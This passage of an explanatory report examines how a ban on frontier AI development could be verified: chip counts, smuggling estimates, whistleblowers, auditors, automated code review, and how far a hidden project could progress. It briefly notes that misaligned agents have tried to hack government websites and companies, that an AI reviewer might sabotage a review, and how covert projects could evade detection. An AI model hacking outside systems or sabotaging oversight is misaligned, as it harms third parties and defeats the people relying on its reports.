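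As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest may not be hard to find, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those in the database are in the United States. Intelligence agencies also have better satellites and can intercept communications. But the owners of the sites in the database were mostly not hiding them, and many had announced them. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and open sources among the less robust supplements to verification. They put more weight on national intelligence work as a whole, whistleblowers and interviews.

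### Counting the chips

A chip count needs no idea of where to look. In its simplest form,

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips in declared data centers − chips broken or scrapped − chips in small sets that nobody has to register

The answer is an upper limit on the hidden stock, because it also includes chips in warehouses, unreported failures and clerical errors.

Counting future production looks feasible because so few companies are involved. Scher and colleagues list several bottlenecks. TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced processors, which a United Nations paper (2025) also emphasizes, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Perhaps two or three plants can run the process that produces most of these chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast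 memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors could put cameras in the plants, count parts at several stages of production, and watch the disposal of defective ones. A rival supply chain would be very hard to build in secret.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100e in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that a correction a month earlier cut the total by about one million H100e, or about 5 percent, because the figures had not properly separated Oracle's chips from those of other owners. That correction was larger than most estimates of what a covert project might hide.

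Inspectors with access to Nvidia's and TSMC's books should be able to count chips much more accurately than outsiders can. But an error of 1 percent would still amount to 200,000 H100 equivalents, and sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is today.

### Chips made in China

American and Taiwanese sales records contain little information about chips that China makes for itself, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Production figures for those chips would have to come from Chinese factories, which are under the authority of the government whose honesty is in question. Foreign records are also incomplete, because front companies have ordered processors for Huawei from factories outside China.

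If inspectors could estimate China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, they would have a partial check on its chip output. China can probably make far more processors than it has the memory to turn into finished chips, so the memory supply limits how many it can finish. That limit will rise if Chinese memory production grows in 2027 and 2028, as analysts expect, and a stockpile of unfinished processors could become usable later.

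The fewer Nvidia chips China buys legally, the less of its stock foreigners can trace. In one forecast, legal imports of several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s would provide about 60 percent of the computing power China acquired in 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Export controls may limit what China could do with a covert project, but they push its purchases toward domestic and smuggled chips, which inspectors would find hardest to count.

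China would also have reason to distrust an American count. The United States has many more chips than China, so the same percentage error in its count would leave more chips unaccounted for.

### Smuggling as a test of the records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions give some idea of how well governments and companies track chips when they have a strong reason to.

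*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects press reports of smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

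A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher and somewhat narrower. It puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI reached it in two ways:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light. The result was a median of 530,000 H100e.
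- **Resale.** For 2024, Epoch AI assumed somewhere between 38 and 150 dealers in China, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Together with similar assumptions for 2025 and an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, this gave a median of 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, although some of the same chips and news stories appear in both. The model's accuracy depends on guesses. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling has come to light, and its central figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the reported H100e.

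The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to count even one customer's chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, as Grunewald recounts. When Nvidia audited it at the American government's request, Nvidia had its own sales records to work from but could find only about 86,000 chips, leaving more than a third missing. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and if all the chips turn up, only one of the largest cases in Epoch AI's list will remain.

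Investigators can also use mismatched customs records to decide where to start looking for smuggled chips, though a mismatch doesn't prove smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Looking for individual shipments catches much less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) searched trade records and found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Kondi considers this almost certainly an undercount because the search could find only chips named in the documents. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Each amount is less than half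 a percent of the gap Juniewicz found.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but he has now told a Senate committee that he believes it is happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling but conceded that no company could stop it alone. The US government had tightened its rules the month before and now requires licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

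One case suggests how the search for hidden data centers and the search for unaccounted chips could support each other. In the Supermicro affair, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone comparing the orders with that capacity could have seen that most of the servers were probably going elsewhere.

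If a site search had a 60 percent chance of finding a covert project and a chip count independently had a 50 percent chance of leading investigators to it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 80 percent. But the two methods would not be fully independent, because a government that falsifies its chip records also controls access to its territory.

Not all smuggled chips would be hidden under a ban. Selling them is legal inside China, dealers advertise them, and the Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to register them. The figure of 660,000 H100e is therefore a measure of how far foreign records of China's stock may be wrong, not a prediction of how many chips China would withhold. A ban would also oblige China to stop a trade it now tolerates. But the smugglers were mostly private traders, and a government hiding its own chips would have far more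 resources and no need to find customers.

A register under a ban would have to record who uses each data center as well as where it is. Megaspeed, for example, rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

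### How many chips might stay hidden

An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape the search for existing chips, but offers no calculation and says nobody knows the number. The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power would escape.

Both estimates depend on judgment, however precise an interval may look, because no government has ever carried out a search like this. Epoch AI's smuggling model starts from reported cases, but it estimates how many chips have been smuggled, not how many a search would miss. Its median, 3 percent of world computing power, is about twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Both figures could be right, since a willing government could find many of the smuggled chips, but the gap suggests that the AI Futures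 Project's range depends on China cooperating with much of the search.

If the world has 20 million H100e, 0.1 to 1.4 percent of them is 20,000 to 280,000, which is within the institute author's guess. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the total. One of the plan's creators thinks others would very likely, though not certainly, detect a project of that size. What those chips could achieve depends mostly on algorithms.

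Chips wear out, so the hidden stock should shrink over time if inspectors can keep new chips from reaching it. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast chips fail. If 5 percent failed each year, a stock of 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 300,000 in ten years.

### Smaller sites for the same computing power

Newer chips compute more per watt, so a hidden stock with a given amount of computing power needs less electricity. Google's Omaha site currently has about 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW for 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts per H100e. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would need about 600 MW at the current rate and about 220 MW at the 2028 rate.

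Even the lower rate is an average over old and new buildings. The last building in the projection would need only about 0.2 kilowatts per H100e.

| Hidden stock | Omaha site in 2026 (1.2 kW per H100e) | Omaha site in 2028 (0.44 kW) | Newest planned building alone (0.2 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 600 MW | 220 MW | 100 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 120 MW | 44 MW | 20 MW |
| 10,000 H100e | 12 MW | 4.4 MW | 2 MW |
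| 1,000 H100e | 1.2 MW | 0.44 MW | 0.2 MW |

These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20 to 40 percent. Including them, 500,000 H100e would fill five or six buildings the size of those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at the 2026 rate, and about two at the 2028 rate. Epoch AI's cost model puts construction, without the computers, at about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the buildings would cost around $7 billion at the 2026 rate and $2.6 billion at the 2028 rate. An intelligence agency might still notice two such buildings, but it would have to rule out a larger number of ordinary industrial sites. At 100 MW, the stock would be close to the size below which Epoch AI says it could miss many sites. Computing power spread over many small sites is also harder to find than the same amount in one place.

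This trend helps a covert project only if it can get the newer chips. Chips that a government hides in 2027 will use as much electricity in 2035 as they did when new. If a ban starts later, hidden sites would therefore be smaller and the world's stock of chips would be larger. The draft treaty's restrictions on designing more efficient chips would make hidden sites easier to detect, as well as slowing AI progress.

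Searching for buildings is not much use for the smaller clusters toward the bottom of the table. A thousand H100e need little more than a megawatt, and many ordinary buildings use that much. Yet by the calculation for the draft treaty, they could exceed its limit on new training runs in about four weeks. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because sampling and approximate measurements make small violations hard to distinguish from noise. For clusters between the draft's registration threshold of 16 H100e and a few thousand chips, enforcement would depend mainly on accurate sales records, honest owners and people willing to report dishonest ones.

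## Finding secret research

Research into better algorithms leaves far fewer traces than a data center. It takes people who understand the field, computers to write code on, and enough chips to test an idea. The result may be a few lines of code that one person can remember. Legal and illegal research can also look alike, because a company making an old model cheaper to run uses much the same people and tools as one designing a better model. Yet the draft treaty's limits on chips will remain effective for long only if research into better algorithms stops.

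### How much hardware an idea needs

Researchers can estimate from published papers how many chips past advances took. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments, and noted the number and type of chips. The list covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

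About half of the 36 innovations took no more computation than training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Barnett could establish the hardware used for only 23 of them. Of those, 13 (57 percent) used less than eight H100s could provide, and 15 (65 percent) used no more than sixteen could. The draft treaty would let anyone own up to sixteen H100s without registering them, so about two-thirds of the 23 could have been developed on unregistered hardware. Most of the others spread a training run over many chips, so they matter less to a project that has few.

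The draft's limits on training would not have stopped much of this work either. Of the 36 innovations, 24 each took less than 10^22 FLOP for all their experiments combined, which is the level at which a single run would need approval. None took as much as 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long sixteen H100s, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would need to repeat some of the experiments.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
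|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into short pieces) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
| FlashAttention (speeds up part of the transformer) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 27 hours |
| DeepSeekMoE (uses only part of the model for each word) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 23 months |

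Leaving out the nine innovations that used almost no computation, Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware about twofold. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform that many operations.

These figures show what researchers used when chips were plentiful. People with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. But papers usually leave out failed experiments, and many also leave out later tests of whether an idea works in large models. Barnett concludes that limits on chips alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

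### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A covert project might make a discovery on a few chips and still gain little from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100.

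Most of the remaining gains seem to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Developers switched from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and they corrected the rule for how much data a model of a given size should get. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that these changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could reconstruct. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

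An innovation that is valuable only at large scale can still be invented with little compute, however. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100. Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale using models of under 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by today's standards, though they already knew what to look for. Small experiments can also mislead researchers, and the first version of the data rule was wrong partly because it relied on them.

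*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress may also have favored methods that work at large scale because developers were building ever larger clusters. A team with only small clusters would look for methods that suit them. Chip limits therefore still allow secret discoveries, but they make many of them less useful until the project gets access to a large cluster, where inspectors are more likely to notice it.

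### A catalog of checks

Scher, who led the writing of the draft treaty, has since examined how governments could check for forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight would help find or discourage covert projects. Twelve would apply to declared high-risk organizations, such as former AI developers that still serve their old models. Five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would keep capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher informally weighed benefits and drawbacks to rank the mechanisms within each group. Among those for covert projects, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering ranked highest.

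### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can expose a project at a military base that no inspector may enter. Scher suggests anonymous channels and large rewards, modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards under a ban would need another source of funding, because a superpower probably wouldn't pay a fine.

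Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and arrange safe travel. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and retaliation would break the treaty. The protection would extend to suppliers, contractors and officials as well as researchers. This matters because an electrician may notice an undeclared data center without knowing anything about AI.

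Whistleblowers are least useful against a lone researcher or a small, loyal group. If n people know about a project and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
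| 10 | 10% | 1% |

In the earlier example, deterring a government that saw a 2 percent risk of catastrophe required an 88 percent chance of detection. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, whistleblowers alone would provide that level of detection only if more than about 210 people knew. Real insiders don't decide independently, since a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the others too. Lower chances are therefore more realistic for a police state, and asylum for families is meant to raise them.

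### Intelligence, interviews and searches

Intelligence agencies can watch known experts and organizations and look for unsuspected projects. Scher expects them to intercept communications, recruit informants, and trace spending on chips and staff. They have a good chance of noticing a company that hires dozens of specialists or a state program that buys thousands of chips. A few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because only its chips and data centers take up much space.

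Agencies can also read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear science. Some people who object to a ban might publish forbidden work openly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Under a ban, a similar silence would be weak evidence of a secret project, because researchers who obey the law would stop publishing too.

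Interviews are best suited to known researchers. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would question people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighboring fields, and would track where they work. Inspectors could compare the answers with each other and with company records. The researcher's home state could send an observer to prevent mistreatment, but someone working on that state's secret program would be unlikely to admit it in front of the observer. Lie detectors would not solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although American intelligence agencies use them on their own staff.

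Once inspectors suspect somebody, they need access to the evidence. Scher proposes international warrants to search buildings, files and computers, perhaps issued by a judge whose appointment the host country approved. Researchers tend to record their ideas and results, so a search of the right office could be decisive.

The draft treaty contains a weaker version, the challenge inspection. If the Council unanimously approved one, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A day is too short to empty a large data center but easily long enough to delete files. Governments also might not use the power. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the host country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

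### Checks inside declared organizations

An AI company that stopped frontier development would still have the staff and knowledge to resume it. Scher would place full-time auditors in such companies, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors could attend meetings, talk to employees and notice if a product team started doing research. They would miss work that employees did elsewhere, and a company might keep them away from key employees.

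A recent investigation gives some idea of how much auditors can learn. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they saw internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

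METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Auditors under a ban would have the easier task of determining whether forbidden research was happening at all. But Anthropic had agreed to the investigation, and a company with something to hide would be less cooperative.

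Human auditors also can't read everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

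For declared organizations, Scher ranks automated code review first. An AI system would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would alert inspectors only when it found something suspicious, which would protect trade secrets. The system could catch an employee who was quietly testing a new training method on company computers. It would miss any code it never received, and proving that a company has submitted everything is difficult. Somebody might also trick the system, or the system might sabotage the review.

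Inspectors could measure some of these weaknesses by planting fake violations and counting how many the review misses. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for the companies' own monitoring. They note that American airport security already adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

The last of the checks Scher considers especially valuable is aimed at covert projects that need a bigger cluster. Developers must hand over their code for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors, probably with automated tools, would search it for methods nobody has seen before. A team that made a discovery on its own hidden chips could not use it in a large declared data center without exposing itself.

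Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer have said that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would badly want to test its ideas at large scale. The check does not address a project that has its own large hidden cluster. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge in verifying research restrictions.

### Are the experts few enough to watch?

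Watching researchers is practical only if inspectors know who they are and there aren't too many. Scher and colleagues offer several estimates, depending on who counts as relevant:

- **Hundreds** of people may be critical to frontier development. This is mostly a common belief in the industry. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model.
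- **About 5,000** people are technical staff at the top AI companies. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues raised the figure to allow for companies that publish no such lists.
- **About 70,000** people attend the top AI conferences.
- **Millions or tens of millions** have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

These are guesses, and Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. A security service could keep track of that many people, although this would put their privacy at risk. Tracking a few hundred would be easy, but one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that algorithms would still improve at about a third of the present rate even if the top 500 stopped work.

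Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher reasons that most people obey the law, investors avoid illegal projects, and the work would carry a stigma. If 5,000 people do the work today, the remaining effort would be the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. That effort might achieve little if it were spread across the world among people working in their spare time, but a government that gathered that many researchers in one place could have enough for a frontier laboratory by Luan's count.

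Criminal law is also a weak deterrent when the state gives the orders. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare covert AI work a serious offense even for people acting under orders, which might give a reluctant official an excuse to refuse. Offering researchers other work could also help. An international center founded in 1994 supported former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

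A list of experts would also go out of date. A student who isn't on it when the ban begins could be a capable researcher ten years later. And the list wouldn't include people trying a completely different approach to machine intelligence.

### When software does the research

Today a covert project needs both chips and experts. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only computing power. Interviews and lists of experts would then be much less useful.

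The leading companies have already automated much of their work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 90 percent of the new code in the company's codebase. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. In November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

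People still choose the main research directions and make the biggest decisions. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup at Anthropic to AI, but most of that comes from AI helping human researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Automated AI researchers seem to lack judgment. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave automated systems the background to 152 papers from a leading conference and compared their choices with those of the human authors. The systems often failed to reach the humans' key decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a covert project could still succeed with systems that make different decisions, as long as those decisions also work.

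AI does much better when success is easy to measure. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Computing for the experiment cost about $18,000, less than the price of one H100. Improvements in training efficiency are also fairly easy to measure, so the research that is most important for a ban to stop may be among the easiest to automate.

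Automation would make secrets easier to keep. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies that might hide rapid progress, compares an AI workforce with the staff of a secret weapons project. Keeping human staff on site for years and recording all their conversations is expensive and makes them less productive. AI workers don't leave the site or talk to journalists, and the project can store everything they read and write. According to the essay, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of them. In the whistleblower table, cutting a project from 300 insiders to 10 would reduce its risk of exposure from 95 percent to 10 percent.

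Those ten might also struggle to convince anyone. The essay's author expects the public to dismiss a claim of dramatic progress as more hype, and a reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the AI's research output or internal papers. Under a ban, whistleblowers might need less proof, because evidence of an undeclared cluster would be enough to justify an inspection.

The project would still need people to build its data center, supply the power and repair the machines, though they might not know what the data center was for. Its AI workers could also attract unwanted attention. Pistillo and colleagues note that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

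AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. Inspectors could use automated tools to scan what models on declared chips read and write for signs of restricted research, or allow only approved models to run on those chips. Scher expects fewer legal and ethical objections to monitoring AI systems this closely than to monitoring people. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so these checks would give high confidence only if inspectors had found nearly every cluster that mattered. Approving models would also be difficult, because no current test can prove that a model is incapable of AI research.

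How much this matters depends on when a ban begins. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If a ban stopped development before then, a covert project would probably still need human experts, who could be questioned or persuaded to talk. If the ban came later, models that can do this research would already exist, and a government could take copies from its own companies or steal them from another country's. Finding the hidden chips would then be the main way to stop a covert project.

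## How far an undetected project could get

Hidden chips threaten a ban only if they can produce something dangerous before anybody finds them. Timely detection means finding a violation while there is still time to stop it. Counting from the day a covert project starts, detection is timely if

time to find the project + time to stop it < time the project needs

Inspectors and informants would have many chances to discover a project that takes ten years, but a six-month project could finish while governments were still arguing over a satellite image.

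### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around two measures, significant quantity and conversion time. A significant quantity is roughly the material a country would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long the country would take to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. It is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

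The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice missing plutonium within a month if it has already been separated from spent fuel, and within three months if it hasn't. A well-prepared state would need less than a month to make a bomb from plutonium metal, so even the nuclear system relies partly on the fear of getting caught.

An AI ban would need similar figures for how many hidden chips would be enough to produce a forbidden system and how long they would take. The number of chips needed falls whenever somebody finds a better training method, whereas physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb roughly constant. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, either.

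### From chips to training runs

At 40 percent of its rated speed, one H100e performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^22 a year.

| Hidden chips | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4 weeks |
| 500,000 H100e | 6.3 × 10^27 | 6 days |

The last column uses 10^26 FLOP because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, reportedly took less computation than that to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders had generally assumed the models took more. A covert project with 10,000 H100e, the low end of one guess at how many would escape a search, could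 therefore repeat such a run in under ten months.

backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks. But the figure is for "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26. If he is right, 10,000 H100e would need almost two and a half years to train it with the older methods.

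A covert team might also lack Anthropic's skill. In IT之家's account, McCandlish added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

A cheater would gain little by matching a 2026 model, since the draft treaty lets everyone keep running existing ones. The danger is that a project could go well beyond them. In ten years, 500,000 H100e could perform 6.3 × 10^28 operations, about 200 times Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. Whether that is enough for superintelligence depends on how the project uses those operations.

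### Why one run is not a research program

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on about 2,000 chips, at a stated cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. A covert project would also have to pay for that work and do it on the same hidden chips.

Suppose a project spends a fifth of its computing power on the final training run and the rest on experiments, failed attempts and generating training data. With 10,000 H100e, the project would then need about four years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and the work around it, instead of the 9.5 months the run would take if it used all the chips. If AI systems do much of the research, they also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

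The project would need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and tasks for its models to practice on. Commercial developers learn every day from their customers where their models fail, but the project would have no customers.

Existing models would give a covert project a head start. Many are free to download, and the project could use them to write code and produce training data. It could also train one of them further. Its next step may therefore cost less than training a model from scratch, although reaching superintelligence would cost more than a single training run.

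### The case for more than a decade

The best-known estimate of how long a covert project would take comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, and it is optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* assumes that China has hidden as many chips as it can and estimates that it would still need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

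In the branch with about 500,000 hidden H100e, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the research hardware. The creators regard computing power as a key driver of progress, so they expect the project to move very slowly.

Plan A would also try to limit what an undetected project could copy, by holding back new algorithms and having official projects improve their models mainly by adding chips.

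The forecasters don't treat the result as settled. Team members had different intuitions while writing the plan, and they list covert projects among the subjects that most need further research.

### Testing the estimate

500,000 H100e is not an extreme assumption for a covert government project in 2029. The team's median estimate of what China could hide in the scenario is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. In Alexander's account, 1.5 percent of the world's chips escape, which would be 3 million. Even private smugglers had moved more than 500,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

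If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, the covert project would take 200 years to do what all the world's research chips do in one. The slowdown would be smaller than that because extra chips bring diminishing returns, as experiments overlap and people can only think so fast. One leading company may also be a fairer comparison than the whole world, because rival companies repeat much of each other's work. The table shows how long 500,000 H100e would take to do one year's research under different assumptions.

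| Increase in chips needed to double research speed | Compared with all 100 million research chips | Compared with one company that has a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 200 years | 40 years |
| 4 times | 14 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 3 years |

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, about a year after the deal begins. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable guess for how long an undetected project would take, if quadrupling the chips doubles the speed and the project's chips should be compared with the whole world's. If either assumption is too optimistic, the project could finish within the ten years or so that Plan A allows. These estimates use the 2029 stock of chips for comparison throughout and leave out any new methods that leak.

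A covert project might not need leaks, because it might rediscover the algorithms that everybody else had agreed not to use. One reader of the plan asked what would stop this, and noted that a human brain may perform around 10^15 operations a second, about as many as one H100. That comparison is crude, but it suggests that 500,000 H100e might be plenty of hardware for a team with much better algorithms. How far the project could get would then depend on how long it took to find them.

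Anthropic's disclosure has made some readers more pessimistic. backslashN considers it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to use the latest methods. Another commenter concludes that a pause couldn't last as long as the plan's modeling suggests. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would take three months on 500,000 hidden H100e but about 12 years on 10,000, so Nesov's point is more reassuring about small projects than about large ones.

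How far a covert project could get also depends on when the deal starts. Plan A begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, and it describes covert projects as much more worrying if a deal comes later. A project that hid its chips after that point would start with AI systems able to do more of the research.

### Do hidden chips wear out?

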